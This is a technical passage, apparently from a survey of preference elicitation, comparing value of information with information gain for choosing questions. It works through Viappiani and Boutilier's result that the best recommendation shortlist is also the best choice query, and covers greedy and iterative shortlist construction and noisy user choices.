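*A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) is about robots that learn a utility function from people's comparisons. Choosing questions by information gain about the function's parameters gives every parameter equal weight, even though some may affect only a few behaviours. Ellis and colleagues instead let the designer define agreement between two utility functions, for example as ranking behaviours alike or predicting the same answers. For each possible answer to a question, their method draws pairs of utility functions from the updated belief and measures how well they agree. It then asks the question with the highest expected agreement. Once all the remaining functions agree, no more questions are needed, even if their parameters differ.

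They tested this on simulated people whose answers matched their true preferences about 95% of the time. In one experiment, the questions came from one set of cases and the learned function had to work on another, where 10 of the 15 features followed a different distribution. Over 50 randomly chosen utility functions, two versions of the method did clearly better than information gain about the parameters, both at predicting answers and at matching rankings. The method also did better when a simulated feeding robot learned from comparisons of one arm's movements and then had to control a different arm, and when the simulated people judged writing on a veterinary forum and the learned function had to judge writing on a philosophy forum.

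These tests favour the new method because the designer gave it information about where the utility function would be used, which the information-gain method lacked. The tests also measured agreement with the true utility function, so they don't show how much better the final choices would have been.

### Bits ignore stakes

Even choosing questions by how much they reveal about the best option can go wrong, because it ignores how much a mistake would matter. Suppose an agent booking a trip has no idea whether the traveller prefers a window or an aisle seat, and the wrong seat would lower her utility by 0.02 points. The agent also thinks there is a 10% chance that she is a light sleeper. If she is, a lively hotel in the centre is 10 points worse than a quiet one. Otherwise it is 2 points better.

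Asking about the seat gains one bit and reduces the expected loss by 0.01 points. If the agent doesn't ask about sleep, it should book the lively hotel, which has an expected loss of 0.1 × 10 = 1 point, compared with 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 points for the quiet one. Asking about sleep gains only 0.47 bits, but it reduces the expected loss by 1 point, a hundred times as much as asking about the seat.

A question can be valuable even if it gains no information about which option is best. Suppose the traveller is choosing between the beach and the mountains. If she swims, she prefers the beach by 10 points or the mountains by 1. If she doesn't, she prefers the mountains by 10 or the beach by 1. All four cases are equally likely. Whether or not she swims, she is equally likely to prefer either holiday, so asking if she swims gains zero bits about the best option. But the agent learns which mistake would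 be worse, which cuts the expected loss from 2.75 points to 0.5.

Information about the whole utility function does at least set a ceiling on value. If all utilities lie within a range of width *R*, then

value of information ≤ *R* × √(0.35 × information gain in bits)

To see why, take the option that the agent recommends after some answer. Before the answer, that option's expected utility was no higher than that of the best option at the time. The gain from changing the recommendation is therefore at most the amount by which the answer raised that option's expected utility. This amount is at most *R* times the amount of probability that the answer shifts from some utility functions to others. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits the average shift to the square root in the formula.

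A question that yields 0.01 bits of information about the utility function can therefore be worth at most 6% of the range. An agent can use this ceiling to discard questions that teach it almost nothing, but the ceiling is no reason to prefer a question that teaches it a lot.

### Why agents use information gain anyway

Information gain takes less computation than value. An agent usually represents its belief by a sample of possible utility functions. It can score a comparison by information about the utility function using only the chance of each answer under each sampled function, but to score the comparison by value, it must also search its catalogue for the best recommendation after each answer.

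In *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation*, Vendrov, Lu and colleagues (2020) used 1,682 films from MovieLens, which form about 1.4 million possible pairs. Checking every pair to find the one with the highest value of information took more than a day. They therefore treated films as points in a continuous space, gradually adjusted a pair of points to raise its value, and then substituted real films. One version took 2.6 seconds per question. Its first question had an average value of 0.083, against 0.084 for the best method tested, and after six questions the loss had fallen from just under 0.3 to 0.03. A faster version handled a million books and 500 sampled users in about a second.

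Vendrov and colleagues compared only methods that pursue value of information, so their experiments show that it has become practical to compute but don't test whether it beats information gain. They argue for value of information on the grounds that often only a small part of what an agent could learn is relevant to the recommendation. *Elicitation-Augmented Bayesian Optimization* (2026) uses another shortcut. Because a comparison has only two possible answers, the formula has just two terms, and the program can evaluate it without random sampling.

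Information gain is also useful when the agent doesn't yet know which decision it will face. Calculating the value of information requires a list of options, and the heart-transplant researchers couldn't list future policies.

Sometimes the options are known but someone else will choose among them, as when an agent interviews a patient and passes the answers to a doctor. *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (2026) keeps the loss from each action but averages over the rules that the other person might follow to choose one. A question that would change the agent's own recommendation is useless if the doctor would make the same choice regardless of the answer.

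Value of information can also fail to guide the agent when no single answer could change the recommendation. Every question then has a value of zero, although some questions that have no value alone are valuable together. Information gain can still rank the questions, because the agent would learn something from most of them. The ranking may be poor, as with the student's furniture, but it lets the agent choose a question to ask.

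### What the experiments found

*Preference Exploration for Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Multiple Outcomes* (Lin, Astudillo and colleagues, 2022) provides the closest head-to-head test. In its setting, a designer runs slow experiments, such as tests of a car, that each produce several outcomes. Between experiments, a program shows the designer two sets of outcomes, and the designer picks the better one. The value-based method, EUBO, selects the pair whose better member has the highest expected utility, which is a shortcut for choosing by value of information. The alternative, BALD, selects the pair with the highest information gain about the designer's utility function.

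The main tests used four simulated problems with three to nine outcomes each, and the simulated designer chose the worse option 10% of the time. After every five comparisons, Lin and colleagues measured the true quality of the program's recommended design. Over 100 runs of each problem, EUBO did at least as well as every alternative at every stage. BALD was only slightly behind when it compared outcomes that seemed achievable based on the experiments so far. A longer test spread 75 comparisons over three rounds, with new experiments after each. EUBO again found better designs than every alternative except a program given the designer's utility function in advance.

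The choice of pairs to compare also mattered. When Lin and colleagues let EUBO compare any outcomes within broad limits, it asked many questions about combinations that no real design could produce, and its estimate of the best design became less accurate as it asked more. Value of information is useful only if the agent has the right list of possible recommendations, because an agent whose list is full of impossible options will ask about choices the person will never have.

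In other experiments the evidence against information gain is weaker. Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia (2013), in *Preference Elicitation For General Random Utility Models*, simulated groups of 100 people and chose whom to ask next for a full ranking of the options. When people largely shared the same tastes, choosing the person whose ranking was expected to give the most information about the model's parameters led to worse predictions of the rankings than choosing at random. Choosing the person whose ranking was expected to do most to settle the least certain comparison between two options led to better predictions than choosing at random. But few of the differences were statistically significant, and none of those measured on real sushi rankings were.

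Zhao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *A Cost-Effective Framework for Preference Elicitation and Aggregation*, ran a similar comparison and found that the two kinds of criterion performed about equally well and that both clearly beat random questions. Ranking ten hotels reveals more than naming a favourite but takes longer, so they also used paid online workers to estimate the time each kind of question needs, and then maximised information gain per unit of time. Information gain has to be divided by time because bits and minutes have no common scale. An agent that uses value of information can subtract the person's time instead, provided that it can express that time in units of utility.

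*Bayes-Optimal Entropy Pursuit for Active Choice-Based Preference Learning* (2017) gives a practical reason to choose questions by how much they reduce entropy. In its simulations, this worked about as well as choosing questions to minimise wrong predictions directly, and it took far less computing. The simulations counted all wrong predictions equally, however, so they couldn't reveal the problem that arises when some errors matter more than others.

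Information gain also compares well with cruder methods. In *BED-LLM* (2025), a language model questioned 200 simulated users about films and then recommended some. A second model rated how well the films suited each user. Choosing questions by information gain led to higher-rated recommendations than using a simpler entropy rule or letting a model choose its own questions.

One weakness of simpler rules is that an unpredictable answer needn't be informative. If everyone answers a confusing question at random, the answer has an entropy of 1 bit but the question's information gain is zero.

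These results suggest that information gain is a reasonable substitute for value of information when its target is limited to realistic options. In the worked examples, it fails badly only when a question is informative but irrelevant, or when the stakes differ greatly between questions. Both conditions are unlikely in tests where every question compares two realistic options.

### GUIDE and ranking uncertainty

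*GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026), a system for choosing investments, selects questions to reduce uncertainty about an investor's whole ranking of portfolios. It represents the investor's possible preferences by 200 sets of weights on qualities such as risk and fees. Each set produces a ranking of all the portfolios, and the entropy of these rankings measures the uncertainty. GUIDE scores each candidate question by the expected fall in this entropy, which it calculates from how each possible answer would change the probabilities of the 200 sets. It then adjusts the scores, for instance by lowering them for kinds of question that have recently yielded little information, and asks the question with the highest score.

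Using one measure lets GUIDE choose between very different questions. It can ask the investor to compare two portfolios, to say whether risk matters more than fees, or to confirm a strict rule such as a maximum level of risk.

Tiwari and colleagues tested GUIDE on five kinds of investor, each played by a language model with hidden preferences. After every question, each system recommended one of the same 75 portfolios, and the test ran 50 times for each kind of investor. The table shows the average loss from the recommended portfolio for GUIDE, a version of GUIDE limited to comparing portfolios, and two earlier systems, OPEN and PEBOL.

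| Questions asked | GUIDE | GUIDE, comparisons only | OPEN | PEBOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.278 | 0.279 | 0.678 | 0.651 |
| 3 | 0.071 | 0.082 | 0.541 | 0.499 |
| 5 | 0.038 | 0.042 | 0.560 | 0.461 |
| 8 | 0.056 | 0.025 | 0.519 | 0.400 |
| 15 | 0.081 | 0.027 | 0.455 | 0.348 |

GUIDE's early lead is weak evidence about the value of ranking entropy as a criterion, because OPEN also chooses questions by information gain and GUIDE has two other features that help it early on. It starts with data from a survey of American investors, and it uses its first questions to identify which qualities matter to the investor. Without these two features, its loss after one question rises to 0.442.

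GUIDE's loss more than doubles after the fifth question. Tiwari and colleagues attribute this to competition between kinds of question, because late in the conversation GUIDE can rate a kind it hasn't used for a while as informative, and asking it can then disturb weights that already fitted well. The version limited to comparisons avoids most of this problem. In normal use GUIDE would stop once the ranking entropy stayed low, but in the test it had to ask all 15 questions.

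If the agent's belief and its model of how people answer were both correct, more answers would never increase the expected loss. The rise suggests that GUIDE misinterprets some answers, or that the five investors differ from the people it expects. Switching to value of information wouldn't fix either problem, since it relies on the same belief and model of answers. But it would give the agent less reason to ask questions near the end, because few answers could still change the recommendation.

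Ranking entropy also treats all changes in the ranking alike. An answer that settles which portfolio is 60th and which is 61st counts as much as one that settles the top two. With 75 portfolios, even slightly different weights will usually put some pair in a different order. Most of the 200 sets of weights therefore have their own ranking, so the entropy of the rankings is close to the entropy of the weights.

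### Which criterion to use

If the agent knows the options and roughly how bad each mistake would be, it should ask the question with the highest value of information after subtracting the burden of answering. If computing this for every question takes too long, the agent can first discard questions that reveal almost nothing about the person's utility function and then evaluate the rest.

When even that is too slow, or every value is zero, the next best method is to choose the question that gives the most information about which option is best. This works well when mistakes are about equally bad across questions. If some mistakes are far worse, as with the light sleeper, the agent should first ask the questions that could prevent them, even when it is fairly sure of the answers.

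If the options will change but the designer knows what kind to expect, the agent should aim to predict the person's choices among options of that kind. It should try to learn the whole utility function only when nobody knows what the answers will be used for.

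## Offering a shortlist and learning from the choice

An agent can recommend and ask at the same time by showing *k* options and letting the person pick one. Viappiani and Boutilier proved that, in a single round with truthful choices, the two aims don't conflict because the best shortlist to choose from is also the best question the agent can ask with *k* options.

*Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets* (2010) first presented the result. A short version, *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries* (2011), is subtitled "There Is No Exploration/Exploitation Tradeoff!" The subtitle is broader than the theorem, because mistaken answers or further rounds can bring the conflict back.

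### Two values for the same shortlist

The shortlist value, or EUS ("expected utility of selection"), measures how good the person's pick is for her if she keeps it:

EUS(*S*) = Σ *P*(she picks *x*) × (expected utility of *x* after she picks it)

The sum covers every option *x* in the shortlist *S*. The question value from the previous section, also called EPU ("expected posterior utility"), instead lets the agent use her pick to recommend anything in the catalogue:

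EPU(*S*) = Σ *P*(she picks *x*) × (highest expected utility of any option after she picks *x*)

EPU is never below EUS. Whatever she picks, the agent could simply recommend that option, so the best recommendation is at least as good.

In the flat search, a student with the lower travel cost picks flat 1 over flat 6, and a student with the higher one picks flat 6, so the pick reveals her travel cost. If she picks flat 1, the agent recommends it, worth 515. If she picks flat 6, the agent recommends flat 4, worth 300 on average. The EPU is therefore 0.7 × 515 + 0.3 × 300 = 450.5. But if she keeps flat 6 she gets only 250, so the EUS is 435.5. Showing flats 1 and 4 also reveals her travel cost, and she can keep either pick without loss, so the EPU and EUS are both 450.5.

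### The proof

Viappiani and Boutilier's proof turns any question into a shortlist. Let *S* contain *x*₁ to *x*ₖ, and let *y*ᵢ be the best recommendation after the person picks *x*ᵢ. The replacement step, *T*, swaps each *x*ᵢ for *y*ᵢ. It turns flats 1 and 6 into flats 1 and 4. The key inequality is

EUS(*T*(*S*)) ≥ EPU(*S*)

The agent could give the person one of the *y*s in two ways. It could show her *S*, see which option she picks and give her the matching *y*, or it could show her all the *y*s and let her take the one she likes best. Whatever her utility function, her own choice is at least as good for her as the matching *y*. Averaged over the agent's belief, the first way is worth EPU(*S*) and the second EUS(*T*(*S*)), so EUS(*T*(*S*)) ≥ EPU(*S*).

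If two answers lead to the same recommendation, *T*(*S*) has fewer than *k* options. The agent can then add any others to reach *k*, because an extra option never hurts someone who always picks her favourite.

Now let *S*\* be a shortlist with the highest EUS. For any other shortlist *S* of the same size,

EPU(*S*) ≤ EUS(*T*(*S*)) ≤ EUS(*S*\*) ≤ EPU(*S*\*)

The first step is the inequality just proved, the second holds because no shortlist has a higher EUS than *S*\*, and the third holds because EPU is never below EUS. So no question of this kind has a higher EPU than *S*\*. Setting *S* = *S*\* shows that the EPU and EUS of *S*\* are equal.

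Because they are equal, whatever the person picks from *S*\* is already the agent's best recommendation. If she takes it and leaves, she will do as well on average as if she had waited for the agent's advice. Someone who leaves early is therefore not stuck with an option the agent showed only to learn about her.

It also follows that the value of information of the best shortlist is its EUS minus the expected utility of the best single option. Ryu and colleagues' film recommender separates questions from recommendations. When no question is worth asking, it draws one possible user from its belief and scores every film for that user. If choices are truthful, the best set of films at that point is worth hardly more than the best single film, so the recommender would lose little by showing that film with almost any others. But a set chosen for one randomly drawn user might leave that film out.

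### Five hotels

Viappiani and Boutilier's worked example has five options with two features each. Call them hotels, rated from 0 to 1 for comfort and location. A guest's utility is

*w* × comfort + (1 − *w*) × location

The agent treats all values of *w* between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The average value of *w* is 0.5, so a hotel's expected utility is the average of its two ratings.

| Hotel | Comfort | Location | Expected utility |
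|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.35 | 0.68 | 0.515 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.550 |
| C | 0 | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0.500 |
| E | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.400 |

If the agent could name only one hotel, it would name B, worth 0.55.

Suppose it shows A and D. A guest prefers A if 0.68 − 0.33*w* is more than *w*, which means *w* is below 0.511. In that case *w* averages 0.256 and A is worth 0.596 to her. Otherwise *w* averages 0.756, and so does D's utility. The EUS is therefore 0.511 × 0.596 + 0.489 × 0.756 = 0.674. After either pick, no other hotel has a higher expected utility than the one she picked, so the EPU is also 0.674.

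The table gives both values for all ten pairs, and the pair that replaces each one after step *T*.

| Hotels shown | EUS | EPU | After *T* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 0.662 | 0.672 | A, D |
| A, C | 0.521 | 0.622 | B, C |
| A, D | 0.674 | 0.674 | A, D |
| A, E | 0.536 | 0.646 | A, D |
| B, C | 0.654 | 0.662 | A, D |
| B, D | 0.567 | 0.658 | A, D |
| B, E | 0.560 | 0.631 | B, C |
| C, D | 0.661 | 0.669 | A, D |
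| C, E | 0.507 | 0.673 | A, D |
| D, E | 0.556 | 0.661 | A, D |

The pair A and D is best on both measures, although neither is the best single hotel. B is a compromise that suits a guest whose tastes the agent doesn't know. When the shortlist has two places, the agent does better by offering one hotel for guests who care about location and another for guests who care about comfort.

A guest offered C and E picks C if *w* is below 0.474, so the agent learns nearly the same thing about her as it would by offering A and D. But if she picks C, she would be better off with A, and if she picks E, she would be much better off with D, which is worth 0.737 to her on average, compared with 0.447 for E. If she keeps her pick, she gets 0.507 on average, less than if the agent had booked B without asking.

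By the theorem, a nearly best shortlist is always a nearly best question. If its EUS is within 0.01 of the maximum, its EPU is too. The reverse is not always true, as C and E show. But step *T* turns C and E into A and D, so an agent never has to show a bad shortlist to ask a good question.

### Why the top *k* make a poor shortlist

Many recommenders display the *k* options with the highest expected utility. Viappiani and Boutilier use an example by Price and Messinger to show how badly this can work. One laptop scores 1 for speed and 0.05 for battery life, and another has these scores reversed. Two balanced laptops score 0.6 on one feature and 0.5 on the other. The buyer is equally likely to be a video editor who cares only about speed or a travelling executive who cares only about battery life.

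Each balanced laptop has an expected utility of 0.55 and each extreme one has 0.525, so the balanced ones are the top two. But a buyer who chooses between the balanced laptops gets a utility of only 0.6, while one who chooses between the extreme laptops gets 1. All the pairs are equally good as questions, because the buyer's choice from any pair reveals which kind of buyer she is, and the agent can then recommend a laptop worth 1 to her. An optimal question may therefore be a bad shortlist.

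Ranking by expected utility scores each option as if it were the only one on offer. A second option adds value only if some people would prefer it to the first, and it adds most if they would strongly prefer it. Viappiani and Boutilier point out that the top *k* would be the right shortlist for someone who picked at random, since every option would be equally likely to be chosen.

The options on a shortlist should cover the range of tastes that the agent considers likely. Options that merely look different may not do this. Two flats on opposite sides of a city make a varied shortlist, but if all the users the agent considers likely want to live near the university, one of the flats is wasted.

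The loss from showing the top *k* items depends on the catalogue. The top two hotels, B and A, have an EUS of 0.662, only 0.012 below the maximum. Viappiani and Boutilier also simulated students with random preferences who searched 187 real rental listings with shortlists of three. Showing the top three led to poor recommendations in the early rounds, but they gradually became as good as those from one of the better methods.

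### Other questions with *k* answers

The proof of the key inequality works for any question, not just a choice from a shortlist. Take a question with *k* possible answers, and let *y*ᵣ be the best recommendation after answer *r*. Asking the question and then recommending the matching *y*ᵣ can't be better for the person than showing her all the *y*s and letting her choose. So in one step, no question with *k* answers is worth more than the best shortlist of *k* options.

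This covers yes-or-no questions about features, and gambles that a person can accept or refuse. "Are you type 4?" was the best question about the four types of person, with a value of 10. Showing options A and B side by side also has a value of 10, because types 1 to 3 pick A, type 4 picks B, and each gets a utility of 10.

It also covers comparisons between imaginary options. Viappiani and Boutilier note that decision researchers often criticise questions about hypothetical products. For a single question, at least, the agent loses nothing by asking only about products the person could actually have.

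The comparison holds, however, only when the question has as many possible answers as the shortlist has options. A question with three possible answers may be worth more than the best pair. The comparison also leaves out the effort of answering. A student may take longer to read the details of two flats than to say whether she wants a furnished one, and she may be more likely to make a mistake when choosing between the flats.

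For this reason, Vendrov and colleagues also let their agent ask users to compare partial descriptions, such as a truck with a coupé or a comedy with a drama. A user who has seen neither of two films may still know which genre she prefers. If the agent asks only one question and the user answers truthfully, such a question can't be more useful than comparing the best pair of real films, but it could still be the better one to ask if it is enough easier to answer.

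### Building a shortlist one option at a time

The theorem also reduces computation, because calculating the EUS of a pair of flats doesn't require searching the whole catalogue after each possible answer. For a catalogue of *n* options, using EUS to find the best question cuts the work by a factor of about *n*.

That still leaves too many shortlists to check. The 187 rental listings form 17,391 pairs, but over 1.8 billion sets of five. Viappiani and Boutilier's greedy method therefore starts with the best single option, then repeatedly adds whichever option raises the EUS most.

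The method works well because of diminishing returns. For a person with a given utility function, a new option adds the amount by which it beats the best one already on the list, or nothing if it doesn't. That amount never increases as the list grows, and the same is true of its average over utility functions.

If no option has negative utility, diminishing returns guarantee that a greedy pair achieves at least 75% of the highest possible EUS. Let *V* be the EUS of the best pair and *m* the expected utility of the first option the agent chooses. The proof has two steps.

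- *V* is at most the sum of the expected utilities of the best pair's two members, so one of them has at least *V*/2. The agent starts with the best single option, so *m* is at least *V*/2 too.
- Adding both members of the best pair to the first option would raise the EUS to at least *V*. By diminishing returns, at least one of them adds half of the missing amount, (*V* − *m*)/2, by itself.

The EUS of the greedy pair is therefore at least *m* + (*V* − *m*)/2, which is at least 3*V*/4. In a greedy list of *k* options, each option closes at least 1/*k* of the remaining gap to the maximum EUS, so the list achieves at least 1 − (1 − 1/*k*)ᵏ of that maximum. This fraction is 70% for three options and falls towards 63% as the list grows. The same guarantees apply to the EPU, because it is never below the EUS and has the same maximum.

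With the laptops, the agent starts with a balanced one and then adds the extreme one that beats it by the most, which gives an EUS of 0.8 out of a possible 1. With the hotels, it picks B and then A, which gives 0.662, or 98% of the maximum.

The guarantee is weaker than it looks, because an agent could exceed 75% with a shortlist from which it learned nothing. Hotel B alone is worth 0.55, which is 82% of 0.674. Adding the same number to every utility also changes the percentage without changing anyone's preferences. The evidence that greedy selection finds informative shortlists comes from experiments. In the simulated flat searches that used pairs of flats and truthful answers, greedy selection did almost as well as checking every pair, and both methods found the student's best flat in about 10 to 15 questions.

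### Improving a shortlist by repeated replacement

The agent can also start with any shortlist and apply step *T* repeatedly until the EUS stops rising, which Viappiani and Boutilier call query iteration. If the user chooses truthfully, no step can make the shortlist worse, either as a set of options or as a question.

Suppose the agent starts with hotels A and C. If the guest picks C, location matters greatly to her and C is the best recommendation. If she picks A, *w* could be anywhere above 0.167, and B is the best recommendation. The new pair is therefore B and C, and the EUS rises from 0.521 to 0.654. Applying *T* again gives A and D, with an EUS of 0.674, and a third application changes nothing. From every starting pair in the example, the agent reaches A and D in at most two steps.

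In a larger catalogue, the agent may get stuck on a shortlist that *T* leaves unchanged but that isn't the best. The worst case is a list containing only the best single option. With only one possible pick, the agent learns nothing and *T* returns the same list.

Viappiani and Boutilier avoid this by choosing the starting list carefully. It begins with the option that has the highest expected utility. For each remaining place, the agent draws a possible utility function from its belief and adds the option with the highest utility under that function, if it is strictly better by the same measure than everything already on the list. The starting list then has a higher EUS than any single option, and since *T* never lowers the EUS, the agent can't end up with a list of one.

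The table shows the average time that each method took to find a shortlist.

| Catalogue | Options shown | Checking every shortlist | Greedy selection | Query iteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 187 rental listings | 2 | 2.55 s | 0.06 s | 0.01 s |
| 187 rental listings | 3 | 97.95 s | 0.07 s | 0.01 s |
| 187 rental listings | 7 | not reported | 0.09 s | 0.01 s |
| 506 housing records | 2 | 41.26 s | 0.06 s | 0.01 s |
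| 506 housing records | 7 | not reported | 0.13 s | 0.03 s |

These times exclude updating the belief after each answer, which usually took less than a second. Every four to eight questions, however, the program had to draw a new sample of 50,000 possible utility functions, and this took 30 to 60 seconds. Finding the shortlist was therefore no longer the slow part for catalogues of this size.

Query iteration usually found slightly worse questions than greedy selection when users answered truthfully, the initial belief was flat, and each shortlist had two options. With shortlists of five and normally distributed preferences, it did almost as well as greedy selection when it used the careful starting list. Viappiani and Boutilier suggest that a more informative initial belief helps the agent start from more promising options.

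*Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (De Toni, Viappiani and colleagues, 2022) applies EUS to plans of action. Its agent helps someone whom a computer program has refused something like a loan. It looks for steps that would reverse the decision, such as cutting expenses or getting a degree, and that require as little effort as possible from this person. An applicant with high medical bills, for example, may be unable to cut her expenses. The agent shows her a few plans, chosen to maximise EUS, and she picks the one she prefers. In tests on synthetic and real-world data, after a handful of questions, the agent's plans required up to 50% less effort from the user than plans from methods that ignore individual preferences.

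EUS measures how good the pick is for the person, although De Toni and colleagues describe it as a measure of information gain. Using EUS to choose questions is justified because EUS equals EPU for the best shortlist.

### Options that vary continuously

The proof requires only that a best recommendation exist after each answer, so it also works for infinite catalogues, such as car designs with adjustable dimensions or animations with adjustable settings. Lin and colleagues proved this for pairs, and Astudillo, Lin and colleagues (2023) extended it to shortlists of any fixed size in *qEUBO*. EUBO, the criterion that Lin and colleagues tested against information gain, is EUS with truthful choices.

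The agent can't list every possible design, so it needs a formula that it can maximise. Lin and colleagues model the designer's utility function with a Gaussian process, a method that treats the utilities of any set of designs as jointly normal. Suppose that two designs have expected utilities *m*₁ and *m*₂, that the difference between their utilities has a standard deviation of *s*, and that *z* = (*m*₁ − *m*₂)/*s*. Then

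EUS = *m*₁ Φ(*z*) + *m*₂ Φ(−*z*) + *s* φ(*z*)

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*, and φ is its density.

The first two terms reward designs the designer will probably like, and the third rewards uncertainty about which one she will prefer. If both designs have an expected utility of 5 and *s* is 1, the EUS is 5.40. If the second has an expected utility of only 4 but *s* is 4, the EUS is 6.15. Two nearly identical designs have nearly identical utilities, which makes *s* small, so the formula favours contrasting pairs without a separate rule for diversity.

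Lin and colleagues' agent uses its model of the experiments to draw one plausible set of results for all the designs, then finds the best pair within that set. This is meant to avoid asking about combinations that no design is likely to produce.

Astudillo and colleagues tested EUBO on six problems with four to seven adjustable features, including car cabs, sushi preferences and an animation of fire. After some random questions, each method asked a simulated person 150 more, and the answers contained some errors. When each question offered two options, EUBO found better options than every alternative on five of the six problems. One alternative, which chose questions by how much they would reveal about the best option, took an average of 13 to 25 seconds per question, compared with 7 to 12 for EUBO. Astudillo and colleagues suggest that the agent could prepare a next question for each possible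 answer while the person is thinking.

The weakness of qEI, EUBO's closest competitor, shows why the current favourite often belongs on the shortlist. qEI scores a shortlist by how much its best option is likely to improve on the favourite. When the agent already knows the favourite's utility well, including it adds almost nothing to this score, so qEI leaves it out. But a comparison reveals only which option is better, so the agent needs to show both to learn whether a new option beats the favourite. Astudillo and colleagues prove that qEI's expected simple regret can stay above a fixed positive amount no matter how many questions the agent asks. With pairs from a finite catalogue and under some technical conditions, EUBO's expected simple regret falls faster than 1/*n* after *n* questions.

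*Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Crash Feedback* (2026) describes EUBO as commonly used, and BoTorch, a standard software library for this kind of search, includes it. *LILO* (2025) applies EUBO to feedback in ordinary language. A language model converts the person's comments into comparisons between outcomes, and EUBO then helps choose what to try next.

When the shortlist has only two options, the agent may no longer need EUS to save computation, because *Knowledge Gradient for Preference Learning* (2026) gives an exact formula for the value of asking about a pair. The formula allows for errors in the answers. With more than two options, even EUBO has no exact formula, so the agent has to estimate it by random sampling.

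#### When one option is fixed

In some applications the agent chooses only one of the two options. *Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Crash Feedback* compares choosing both options with choosing one and pairing it with either the last option tried or the best so far.

The theorem can fail when one option has to stay on the screen, because *T* might replace it. Suppose hotel C has to stay. The best recommendation pairs it with D, with an EUS of 0.661, but the best question pairs it with E, with an EPU of 0.673. Recommending and learning therefore conflict again, even though the guest still answers truthfully.

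*Consecutive Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (2025) compares each new option with a fixed reference and models the possibility that the person has no clear preference. It had lower regret than EUBO on all its test functions. On three of them, it cut the total regret across several levels of answer error by 21% to 70%. These results don't contradict the theorem, which assumes that the agent chooses the whole shortlist and that the person always picks her favourite.

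### Very large catalogues

Greedy selection checks every option in the catalogue each time it adds one to the list. Vendrov and colleagues found that it took 17.6 seconds to choose five books from a million, with 500 sampled utility functions. Their gradient method avoids most of that work by moving imaginary items around a continuous space and then replacing them with real ones.

The fastest version uses the theorem directly. Computing a question's value normally requires one set of items to show and another to recommend after each answer. For the best shortlist, the two sets can be the same, so the program adjusts a single set for both purposes. This took 1 second for five books, compared with 3.1 seconds for a slower version that keeps two sets and adjusts them in turn.

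The program must then replace its imaginary items with real ones. Vendrov and colleagues do this with step *T*. For each item on the imaginary shortlist, they work out what picking it would reveal about the person, then show the best real item for someone who made that pick. If two picks lead to the same item, the program uses the next best for one of them. Using the nearest real item to each imaginary one could ruin a good question, because the two nearest films might differ only in some way that reveals nothing useful.

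If users choose truthfully, this last step can't lower the question value. But the program can still end up with a poor shortlist if its search starts in the wrong place. On a catalogue of 200,000 books, one way of choosing the starting point gave first questions worth about 0.076, compared with 0.089 for other methods. Starting from the favourite books of randomly drawn users, as Viappiani and Boutilier do, made the gradient method competitive again.

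### How long the shortlist should be

The theorem compares shortlists of the same size. If the guest chooses truthfully, a longer shortlist is never worse to choose from, but each extra option adds less than the one before. The best single hotel is worth 0.55, the best pair (A and D) 0.674, the best three (A, C and D) 0.680, and the best four 0.684. The fifth hotel, E, adds nothing, since no guest would prefer it to all the others. Knowing *w* exactly would also be worth 0.684, so one comparison between A and D captures 92% of what the agent could gain by learning *w* exactly.

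Longer lists are more useful when tastes vary in many ways. In Vendrov and colleagues' tests on MovieLens, the best methods cut the loss to about a tenth of its initial value after five or six questions when each question offered two films, but after only three or four when each offered five. Astudillo and colleagues found a clear benefit from showing four options instead of two, and a smaller and less consistent one from showing six instead of four. Neither comparison included the extra time it takes to read a longer list.

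Dong, Jhunjhunwala and Kanoria (2026), in *Right-Sizing Communication and Recommendation Set Size in AI-Assisted Search*, ask how much a shopper should tell an agent before seeing a list. In their model, the shopper sends the agent a message about her tastes, and the agent replies with *n* products. A more precise message takes more effort, and reading the list takes effort proportional to the logarithm of *n*.

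How much the shopper should describe before choosing from a list depends on how the agent fills it. If the agent draws products at random according to its belief about her favourite, she should either describe part of what she wants and let the list cover the rest, or say nothing and rely on the list, depending on how much effort describing and browsing take. If the agent can instead give her message the ideal amount of extra weight, and products have many features, she should only describe or only browse, whichever takes less effort.

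Dong and colleagues give an example with 15 features in which the best list has 15 products. Their agent draws each product independently, so it may show several that suit the same taste. An agent that chose products to complement one another would probably need fewer. Their model also favors long lists because the burden on the shopper grows logarithmically with the list's length, so going from 10 products to 20 adds no more burden than going from one to two. If reading about each product takes about the same time, the best list will be shorter.

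## Checking whether the best shortlist is still the best question

The proof that the best shortlist is also the best question assumes that the person always picks her favourite, that she has several options to choose from, that reading them takes her no time or effort, and that seeing them doesn't change what she wants. Real users violate all four assumptions to some degree. Some of these violations barely matter, but others make learning and recommending conflict again.

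### Slips at a constant rate

Suppose a hotel guest picks each hotel that isn't her favourite with the same small probability, perhaps because she taps the wrong picture. Viappiani and Boutilier prove that the equivalence still holds with one change: the best shortlist of *at most* *k* options is the best question with at most *k* options.

The earlier argument still works because replacing the options doesn't change the slip rate. One replacement has the high probability and each of the others has the slip probability, whether the agent gives the guest the replacement that matches her pick or lets her choose among the replacements. When she chooses, the one she likes best has the high probability.

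The words "at most" matter because every extra option is another one she could choose by mistake. If she picks each wrong hotel with probability 0.1, hotels A and D have an EUS of 0.641. Adding B, the best third hotel at this slip rate, lowers it to 0.631, so an agent with room for three hotels should show two. Greedy selection also becomes less dependable, because adding an option can now lower the EUS. A randomised version guarantees only 37% of the best EUS on average, compared with 63% when choices are truthful.

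A designer can estimate the slip rate by asking questions with obvious answers. If flat 1 is both cheaper and nearer than flat 2, a student who picks flat 2 has probably slipped. If she makes many more mistakes on difficult comparisons than on easy ones like this, her error rate isn't constant.

### Mistakes between close options

People are more likely to confuse two options that are almost equally good. In the logistic model, if two options differ in utility by *z*, the chance that a person picks the worse one is

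1/(1 + exp(γ*z*))

where a higher γ means fewer mistakes. At γ = 10, she picks the worse option 27% of the time if the difference is 0.1 and less than 1% of the time if it is 0.5.

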